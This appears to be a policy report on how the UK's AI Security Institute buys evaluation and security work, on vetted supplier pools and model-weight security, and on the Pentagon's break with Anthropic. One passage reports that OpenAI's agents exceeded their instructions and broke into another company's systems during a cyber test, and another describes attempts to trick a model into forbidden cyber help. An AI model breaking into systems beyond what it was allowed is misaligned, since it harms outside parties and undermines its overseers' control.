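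A contract could require a security qualification and still attract many bidders. In its *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024), DSIT sought a firm to test up to 20 of the Institute's applications a year for weaknesses. The firm had to follow CHECK, the National Cyber Security Centre's standard for such tests. Fourteen firms bid, and a small Welsh company won. Many British firms already do this kind of work for government. An equally strict standard in a newer field, such as testing models for biological risk, could leave far fewer eligible bidders.

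| Work and date of contract | How DSIT bought it | Bids | Supplier | Value before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests for models with tools, January 2024 | Direct award | 1 | FutureHouse | £235,084 |
| Automated chemistry and biology tests, July 2024 | Call-off from RM6200 | 4 | Deloitte | £400,000 |
| Laboratory trial in biology, August 2024 | Call-off from a research purchasing system | 2 | Imperial College Projects | £210,281 |
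| Security testing of applications, November 2024 | Call-off from a cyber purchasing system | 14 | Arcanum Information Security | £150,000 |
| Chemistry and biology evaluations, February 2025 | Open competition | 3 | Deloitte | £950,000 |
| Cyber and autonomy research partner, July 2025 | Call-off from RM6200 | 18 | Rethink Priorities UK | £5,000,000 |
| Participants for human studies, August 2025 | Call-off from RM6200 | 2 | Prolific | £5,000,000 |
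| Review of risk assessment methods, October 2025 | Direct award | 1 | SaferAI | £63,543 |

### Direct awards

DSIT's largest published direct award in AI testing was for its own programme, not the Institute's. In January 2026 it chose the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The four-year contract starts in April 2026 and is worth £10.5 million before tax. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) justifies the direct award on the legal ground that competition was absent for technical reasons and there were no reasonable alternatives.

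DSIT did not explain the technical reasons. The Centre is meant to develop tools for testing AI, research ways to measure highly capable systems, help companies check their own testing products, and share knowledge across the industry. A national measurement laboratory has obvious advantages for setting common standards, and industry might not trust a centre run by a company that sells competing tests. But universities and private evaluators also research AI testing, and 18 organisations had bid for the Institute's research and evaluation contract six months earlier. DSIT may have had good evidence that none of them could run the Centre, but the published justification doesn't include any.

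Rivals had little time to object. DSIT published its reasons at 10:39 on 7 January and the award decision 31 minutes later. The standstill ended on 16 January, and the parties signed the contract on 21 January. The contract's published performance targets include at least three research outputs and three events or external engagements a year. The Centre could meet these targets without producing a useful test.

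DSIT has used direct awards to hire specialists from abroad for the Institute. Besides FutureHouse and SaferAI, it hired Pattern Labs, a company with a Delaware address, for cyber evaluation and advice on safeguards (DSIT, 2024). It agreed to pay £195,434 in January 2024, then extended the contract that spring and raised its value by half, to £293,151. Direct awards therefore don't always go to familiar domestic suppliers. Given the Ministry of Defence's nationality rule for the boards of cleared companies, the foreign suppliers probably didn't hold SECRET British material in their own offices.

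A more familiar reason for avoiding competition is that a supplier is already doing the work. In June 2026, DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to keep providing security and programme support to the Institute, because the work needed "immediate continuity of delivery" (DSIT, 2026). The contract was worth £50,490, according to BidSonar's *Security and Programme Delivery Support for AI Security Institute* (2026).

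DSIT's public summary of the June award gives this practical reason but no legal ground. The need for continuity could fit either of two grounds in the Act: urgency, or further purchases from an existing supplier. Urgency would be hard to argue if the previous contract had reached its planned end date. To rely on the existing-supplier ground, DSIT would have to show that a new firm's service would be different or incompatible enough to cause disproportionate technical difficulties. The contract was worth £50,490, well below the usual threshold for the Act's main duties, so DSIT may not have needed either ground unless it had to count this contract together with earlier ones.

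DSIT did cite the existing-supplier ground for an earlier Avella contract, dated October 2025, according to Stotles' *Service of a cyber security expert (Amended)*, a copy of the notice on a procurement data site. But the same notice is also headed "Single supplier - technical reasons", which is the separate ground that DSIT used for the National Physical Laboratory. DSIT (2025) explained what is probably the same contract more plainly, saying that Avella was passing on its cyber expertise to a permanent member of staff. That is a sensible reason to keep a supplier for a few months, but it has little to do with technical incompatibility. The contract's value is £98,736 in DSIT's notice and £164,560 in Stotles' copy. These amounts match three and five months at the original rate, so DSIT may have extended the contract.

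Competition for a contract of this size was possible. In the same summer, Avella won £47,300 of unrelated DSIT work on digital identity after a short competition, according to Contracts Finder's *OfDIA Cyber Security Consultancy* (2026). Bidding closed on 17 June and work began on 20 July. A month's wait might have been unacceptable for the Institute's security support, but DSIT could have avoided it by starting a competition earlier.

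### A planned framework and an industry day

In January 2025, DSIT proposed a £19.5 million framework that would have given the Institute its own list of specialist suppliers. DSIT wanted firms that could, for example, attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, study persuasion and deception, or recruit people for surveys. The framework wasn't meant for general suppliers of AI software and integration, which already had other ways to sell to government. The OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marking and the Cyber Essentials requirement were fairly modest for such sensitive subjects, although DSIT planned to add more detailed security requirements in the tender documents.

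DSIT expected to advertise the framework on 1 May 2025, but warned that it might not go ahead. No tender or award notice seems to have followed, so it is unclear whether DSIT ever set it up. DSIT kept using other lists, hiring Rethink Priorities and Prolific through RM6200 that summer. In December 2025 it hired RAND Europe through a dynamic purchasing system to develop ways of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). If DSIT dropped the framework, new firms may have benefited, because an ordinary framework would probably have shut them out for up to three years.

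In March 2025 the Institute held an industry day in London, where suppliers could meet its research teams. The venue had limited space, and firms had to apply for places by describing, in no more than 250 words, what they did and how it would help the Institute. According to DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025), the Institute would choose among applicants at its discretion, looking for strong expertise relevant to its research. Applications closed 13 days after the notice appeared.

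DSIT said that attendance would not count as pre-qualification and that firms that stayed away could still bid later. This gave those firms formal protection, but attendees could talk to the people who would use the work, and an informal conversation can help a firm decide which later contracts are worth bidding for. A young company without a track record was less likely to get a place, although it probably had the most to learn. For a joint programme with the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, DSIT instead used a public call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, which had no limit on places.

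### Grants and the evaluation fund

Researchers could work with the Institute through grants, without winning a government contract. The AISI Challenge Fund, which closed to applications in August 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to AI experts anywhere in the world. DSIT (2025) listed priority subjects but welcomed other ideas. The programme was worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum.

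The Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under control. The programme was announced at £15 million, and its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. These grants suit research that outsiders can do with public information. They are less useful for research that needs secret threat information, because a grant alone doesn't give researchers permission to see it.

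An earlier fund, for outside evaluations, was closer to the Institute's own testing. In October 2024 DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small or medium-sized firm, to administer it (DSIT 2025). The Institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run for dangerous capabilities, and it could use a fund to pay many test-writers without a separate government competition for each. The contract was worth £2.3 million, but DSIT did not say how much of that was Smarter Society's fee and how much, if any, the firm passed on.

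Both the Challenge Fund and the evaluation fund could have brought in researchers who had never worked for government. DSIT didn't name the recipients in its notices, so it is hard to tell whether either fund did.

### Gaps in the public record

Some notices appeared too late for a rival to act on them. DSIT paid SpecOps, a Seattle company, £999,600 to build imitation corporate networks on which the Institute could test whether an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish (DSIT, 2025). The contract ended in April 2025, but DSIT didn't publish the award until June. It took almost a year to publish the Smarter Society award, and it also published one of Avella's awards late, which it blamed on an administrative oversight. A firm that searched the records regularly could still have missed some contracts, because DSIT titled three of its notices "235084", "5000000" and "Justification".

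DSIT (2024) and later notices label four contracts "call-off from a dynamic purchasing system". Three are with SpecOps, Smarter Society and RAND Europe, and the fourth is a £298,630 contract with the AI company Faculty to study attacks on safeguards. Contracts Finder, the government website that publishes the notices, defines the label as either a small competition or a direct purchase. DSIT described the Faculty work as tendered, but did not report the number of bids for any of the four contracts, which together were worth about £3.9 million. A related contract with Hack The Box covered imitation infrastructure networks and was worth £590,500, according to Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*.

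Contracts exempted on national-security grounds may not be published at all. If DSIT buys its most sensitive testing this way, the published contracts overstate how many suppliers can compete for it. The Institute can still impose some security requirements in a public contract. It told bidders for the imitation corporate networks not to try the tasks on any AI model that keeps logs, presumably to keep the tasks and their solutions from leaking.

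DSIT's award notices don't show whether the suppliers did good work. Deloitte won two chemistry and biology contracts, but the notices contain no assessment of the tests it wrote. They also don't reliably show how DSIT compared the bids. In the award notice for the £950,000 contract, DSIT listed price as the only criterion, although it had told bidders at the start that other criteria would count too.

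DSIT also doesn't name losing bidders or estimate how many other organisations could have done the work. Three suppliers bid in the open chemistry and biology competition, but the award notice wouldn't show organisations, such as a university laboratory, that read the documents and gave up or never heard about the contract.

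## What security does a small vetted pool buy?

Supporters of a small vetted pool argue that it reduces the risk of leaks, which grows with every organisation that holds a secret. They also hope it will allow closer checks on staff and owners, more frequent inspections and a faster response in an emergency.

### Fewer places to leak from

A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing a supplier could lose. These numbers, which the developer sets by training, hold nearly everything the model can do. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND. A thief with the weights of a similar model could run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the developer couldn't get the copy back.

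The public record contains few such losses. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both can be true because a leak by someone who already had access may not count as theft. The record is also incomplete. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

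Secrets that a person can remember are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the know-how behind better AI systems. A biological test question or a warning about a particular weapon-maker can leak in the same way.

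Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding a secret has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, independently of the others. The probability that three organisations all avoid a breach that year is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the chance of at least one is 5.9%. For *n* organisations, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Organisations holding the secret | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Chance over five years |
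|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 26.1% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 55.4% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 86.7% |

A pool of three organisations is much less likely to suffer a breach than a pool of twenty, but it still has about a one in four chance of one within five years. A small pool is therefore better suited to protecting secrets that soon go out of date than secrets that must be kept for decades.

Nobody has published a reliable breach rate to replace the 2%. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of 38 kinds of attack from 1 to 5 for different attackers, but these scores don't give the yearly risk for a real firm. The calculation also depends on several assumptions that are probably false.

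Some firms are riskier than others. Suppose three well-funded firms each have a 0.5% chance of a breach each year, so the chance of at least one breach in the pool is about 1.5%. Admitting one careless firm with a 10% chance raises that to 11.3%, while admitting seventeen more firms as good as the original three raises it only to 9.5%. In this example, strict vetting does more for security than a cap on the number of firms. Even well-funded organisations can be breached, though. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among those that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

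Breaches aren't independent either, because firms use the same cloud services, software and contractors. Suppose half of each firm's 2% risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a cloud service that all the firms use. The chance of at least one breach falls to 3.9% for three firms and 19% for twenty, so keeping the pool small reduces the risk by less than the simple sum suggests. But a breach of the shared service would expose all the firms at once, which is especially bad if each holds a different secret.

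A small pool may also make each member a more attractive target. An intelligence service that would have spread its hackers across twenty firms can concentrate them on three. For three firms to be as risky together as twenty firms at 2% each, each one's yearly risk would have to rise to 12.6%, more than six times as high. A state that badly wants one particular secret might raise the risk that much, since it can keep trying, but criminals looking for any easy victim probably wouldn't.

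Finally, this calculation applies only if every organisation holds the whole secret. If a ministry divides its test questions among twenty laboratories, and none can see another's share, each question has a single holder and a 2% risk of leaking. If three laboratories all hold the full set, each question has a 5.9% risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this separation compartmentalisation and treat it as the central principle for protecting know-how. Access to model weights can be limited in a similar way. RAND notes that most people who use a model don't need a copy of its weights. A laboratory can test the model through a restricted connection, which doesn't add another place to steal the weights from.

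### Insiders and foreign owners

Good computer security doesn't help much if a supplier hires a spy. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research programme, describes how the Justice Department charged a Chinese national living in California with stealing AI secrets from Google, his employer, to start a company in China. In another case, an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model.

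Governments can investigate people in ways that companies can't, for example by searching the Security Service's records. The closest private substitute is probably the vetting system in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from AI developers. The system has five tiers, from basic checks to verified interviews with the employee and referees. Thiergart and colleagues consider it the strongest vetting that private companies could feasibly run, but they leave open whether it would be enough without government help. Their doubt is good evidence that official clearance adds something, although nobody has measured how much.

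But a pool with fewer firms doesn't necessarily have fewer insiders. If three large companies each gave a hundred people access to a secret, and twenty small laboratories each gave access to five, the large companies would have three times as many people to vet. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens to secure them. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

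Checks on foreign ownership don't depend on a small pool either. They justify a cap only if officials have too little time to investigate all the applicants properly.

### Inspection and emergencies

Inspectors have limited time, so a smaller pool lets them check each supplier more often. Suppose an agency has time for six thorough inspections a year. It can visit each of three suppliers twice a year, but each of twenty suppliers only about once every three years. The think tank Third Way says in *Check Before Launch* that the $15 million budget of CAISI, the American government's model-testing centre, is too small for reliable testing.

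Inspectors also need to know what to look for. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked possible improvements to AI security. They ranked agreed methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance, and standards for the toughest mock attacks second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such services and which DSIT hired when it was called Pattern Labs. They disclose this interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Still, if the field lacks agreed audit methods, frequent visits to three suppliers could miss the same weakness every time.

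A buyer can hold a supplier to account by threatening to end its contract, but the threat is weaker if only two other firms could take over. The public may not be able to judge the suppliers at all. In June 2026 US senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for AI, warning that the government would probably lose public trust without accountability (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

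The argument about emergencies is stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers normally don't have the secret intelligence about hackers that governments have. If an agency learns that a hostile state has found a way into a common type of server, it can warn cleared security chiefs the same day, but it has to prepare a version without secrets before it can warn anyone else. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' exercise ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance. But officials can share a warning with cleared staff at many firms, so the benefit comes mostly from having clearances and contacts in place before the emergency. Limiting the number of developers helps only if a longer list of contacts would slow the response or make a leak more likely.

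### What it takes to stop a state

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Outside security reviews and tracking of every copy of the weights |
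| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, and fewer people with access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers |

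In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels come largely from interviews with 32 experts, who agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would ever be much of an obstacle to the most capable states.

Thiergart and colleagues have since described the highest level in more detail. They imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. To resist it, a developer would keep its most dangerous models on a network with no outside connection. Each set of weights would stay in an enclave within a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. Only people with the highest vetting could enter the secure areas without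 an escort, and they would have to go in pairs.

These precautions might force companies that train one model across several distant sites to stop or find a new method. Chip designers would need years to add some of the security features. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national programme to get there.

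For a buyer worried about foreign states, the level of protection therefore matters more than the size of the pool. Three suppliers at SL2 could all lose their secrets to a determined intelligence service. But the need for SL5 is also officials' best argument for a cap, because few companies could afford SL5 precautions and the government could probably help only a few of them. If it can protect four suppliers against a hostile state, a fifth with weaker protection could lose a secret that the other four had kept. This argument applies to the weights of the most dangerous models and perhaps to the most sensitive threat information. It doesn't justify capping the number of firms that do OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE work, for which Britain asks for much less protection.

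### Two restricted releases

In 2026 two AI developers set up vetted pools of customers, for reasons similar to those a government has for vetting its suppliers.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similarly capable models soon, and it wanted defenders to fix the flaws before attackers could use them. So it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

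Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos on the first day, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. The group kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's source, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond a contractor's systems, The Next Web reported. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so this was much less serious than a theft of the weights. But the weak point seems to have been a contractor and not one of the roughly fifty chosen organisations, so a risk calculation that counted only those organisations would have left it out.

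By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two reasons why the pool couldn't stay small. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools to defend themselves. In October it opened three tiers of access to qualifying security professionals. Vetted biologists can now also apply for access to a newer model, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

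In about six months, Anthropic went from a list of invited organisations to something much closer to a vetting rule. The small pool gave defenders a head start, but nobody can say how many attacks it prevented. A company left out of the first group had to wait while its competitors repaired their software.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had become the first of its models to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At this level a model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

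OpenAI released its Astra model widely but restricted its most dangerous capabilities. The public version can review and repair code but refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak programme. The company admitted that its safeguards would hinder some legitimate work.

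OpenAI wanted to guard against malicious users and against the model taking unauthorised actions. Vetting customers helps mainly with malicious users, because vetted customers are less likely to try to trick the model into giving forbidden help. In tests that tried such tricks to get cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and OpenAI has other filters too. But a model could exceed its instructions even in a trusted laboratory, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into another company's systems during a cyber test.

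### Calls for stricter vetting

Some groups want the government to test the models as well as check the suppliers. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the Trump administration to review the largest developers' new models before release for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. Only developers that passed would be eligible for federal contracts (Godoy 2026, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, Reuters). The proposal would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would set up a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

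Americans for Responsible Innovation wants officials to decide which developers to review, not which individual models. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that a system's abilities now come from models, the software around them and computing power together. Reviewing one model alone could miss what the developer can build with it.

This proposal would vet suppliers without capping their number. Unlike clearances, it also covers whether a supplier's model would help someone attack a power station.

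The hard part is deciding what counts as failing. If a model fails for being capable of serious cyberattacks, the government would cut itself off from the models its own cyber defenders most want. If it fails for having safeguards that are too weak, CAISI would need a reliable way to measure safeguards. Anthropic said in June that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities.

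Third Way goes further and wants to keep any model that fails such a review off the market. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger CAISI, as part of a plan that would override state AI laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A policy fellowship project described in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls for published criteria for "trusted partners" under a presidential order on frontier AI. Without them, a rejected company can't easily tell whether it failed a security test or officials preferred someone else.

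Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the four awards that the Pentagon made for frontier AI in 2025 and doubts that it tested the suppliers' models properly. Testing and risk assessment for military systems normally take much longer than these awards did, she told DefenseScoop, and the Pentagon had recently halved the staff of its main operational testing office. She judged from public test results that the four commercial models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military work.

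Khlaaf also considers commercial models riskier than models built for military use. She pointed to Grok, a chatbot that praised Hitler after its developer, xAI, changed its standing instructions. She argued that if a company can change how a model responds so easily, the company or an enemy could do the same to a model the military relies on.

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have answered Khlaaf publicly. It could have pointed out that some of the work was experimental, and she accepts that experimental contracts may not need full testing. But she thought an independent assessment was essential because the Pentagon had announced the awards as a way to address critical national security challenges. She relied on public information, so the Pentagon may have done tests it never published.

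Her objection weakens the argument about inspection. A short list of suppliers makes thorough testing easier, but officials still have to do the testing, and a company's place on the list is poor evidence that they did. The objection doesn't weaken the argument about leaks, since a company can guard its secrets well and still sell an unreliable model.

### One national project

If three developers are easier to protect than twenty, one might be easier still. Some people therefore want Western countries to combine their most advanced AI work into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

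They accept that a single project has security advantages. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than each of several competing projects would, and its close ties to the government would probably give it access to the best official protection.

But a merged project would still have weak points in its staff and buildings, and it could have more of them if it grew larger than the separate projects combined. It might also provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them earlier, before its defences are ready. In the simple calculation, one project has a 2% risk of a successful attack, while three have a combined risk of 5.9%. That advantage would disappear if the merger made a successful attack three times as likely.

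Hadshar and Davidson conclude that weights would be harder to steal from a single project but that thieves would want them more, and they don't know which effect would be larger. Which effect is larger probably depends on the thief. A criminal group might not be able to break into a heavily protected national project however much it wanted to. China has far more resources and would have a stronger motive. Merging projects into one is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

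The government could also get some of the benefits without merging companies, by requiring or providing strong security at several of them. Research could make that security cheaper. Supporters of a single project therefore have to show that it would be safer than several well-protected companies, not just the companies as they are now.

Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly about concentrated power, not theft. A single project would face no Western competitor, and fewer independent experts would be able to expose wrongdoing inside it. Its leaders could more easily keep the best systems for themselves or build hidden loyalties into them. For this reason, their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, although they call their work a rough note and the question very uncertain.

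## What did the Pentagon's break with Anthropic show?

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, banned Anthropic, the AI company it relied on most for secret work. The ban came after Anthropic, which had already passed the department's security checks, refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude.

### From vetted supplier to supply-chain risk

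American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. It records that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude was also approved for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information.

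By July 2025 the Pentagon had made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Of the four, only Anthropic had models in use on classified networks, through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon therefore had only one supplier of frontier AI for its classified work, though no official seems to have set that limit.

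Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

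Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law didn't anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon to stay within the law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for buying AI.

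The two sides also disagreed about a military operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in it in a conversation with a software vendor. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Michael also said that at a December meeting Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits.

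On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

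Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work that had nothing to do with the military.

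Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies acted faster, and the Treasury and the State Department were among those that cut off Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause all agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models, so the dispute reached well beyond the military uses that had started it.

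Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, a California judge suspended the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a separate designation that only it could review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, and described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained".

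On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put AI on its classified networks. Oracle brought the number to eight. The Pentagon had gone from one working supplier to eight approved partners, though not necessarily eight replacements for Claude. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies rather than model makers.

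### Getting Claude out

Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting in February that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", but the Pentagon took more than seven months to move to them.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It isn't clear whether he was counting systems, users or contracts. On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, which a spokesperson separately confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Hegseth's six-month deadline had passed in late August and the 180-day deadline on 1 September, so the Pentagon missed the later one by about five weeks.

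The move may therefore be finished, but the evidence is the Pentagon's own statement. The Pentagon made the statement in response to a question from the BBC, whose reporters had heard from several people that Claude was still widely used. The BBC's story, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites people who said the military had used Claude only a week earlier, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran.

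Michael's account and the BBC's differ about Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources cited Maven when explaining why Claude was so hard to remove. Both could be right if Palantir replaced Claude in Maven's main functions and some users kept using Claude for other work. Otherwise, either Michael was too optimistic or the sources were out of date.

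Removing Claude was slow largely because it was one part of a longer process. Analysts use Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's reporting. A new model has to fit into that process, and it may word its answers differently, make different mistakes or respond badly to instructions that staff wrote for Claude.

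Before the military could use a new Claude model, cloud providers and the Pentagon also had to check its security, give it realistic prompts, and compare its answers with known baselines and human answers. They presumably had to do the same for Claude's replacements. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

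Anthropic could have made it harder for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, but Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move if the Pentagon decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier. The Pentagon was dependent on Anthropic even with that offer.

In September, Michael said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, it was wrong that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". His reason was that the model might fall behind its competitors, leaving troops with a worse tool. This is a stronger argument for using several suppliers than the dispute is, because it applies even when the buyer and supplier get on well.

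It's less clear how good the replacements are. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. That may be true, since OpenAI had released better models during the migration. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was defending the decision to leave. He also gave reporters users' opinions, not test results.

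The BBC's October reporting suggests more doubt. Its sources called Claude a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information. One said Pentagon employees had kept using Anthropic's models, including the powerful Mythos models, throughout the dispute. A former senior defence official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools when Hegseth first gave the order. These people were in a position to know what their colleagues thought. Still, reluctance to give up a familiar tool is weak evidence that its replacement is worse, and some of the sources were contractors who may have had money at stake.

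One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce work that took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, where staff couldn't build their own AI agents or connect a model to their email. A different model would have the same problem there. This is evidence that security restrictions and slow installation can hurt productivity more than the choice of supplier does, at least in office work.

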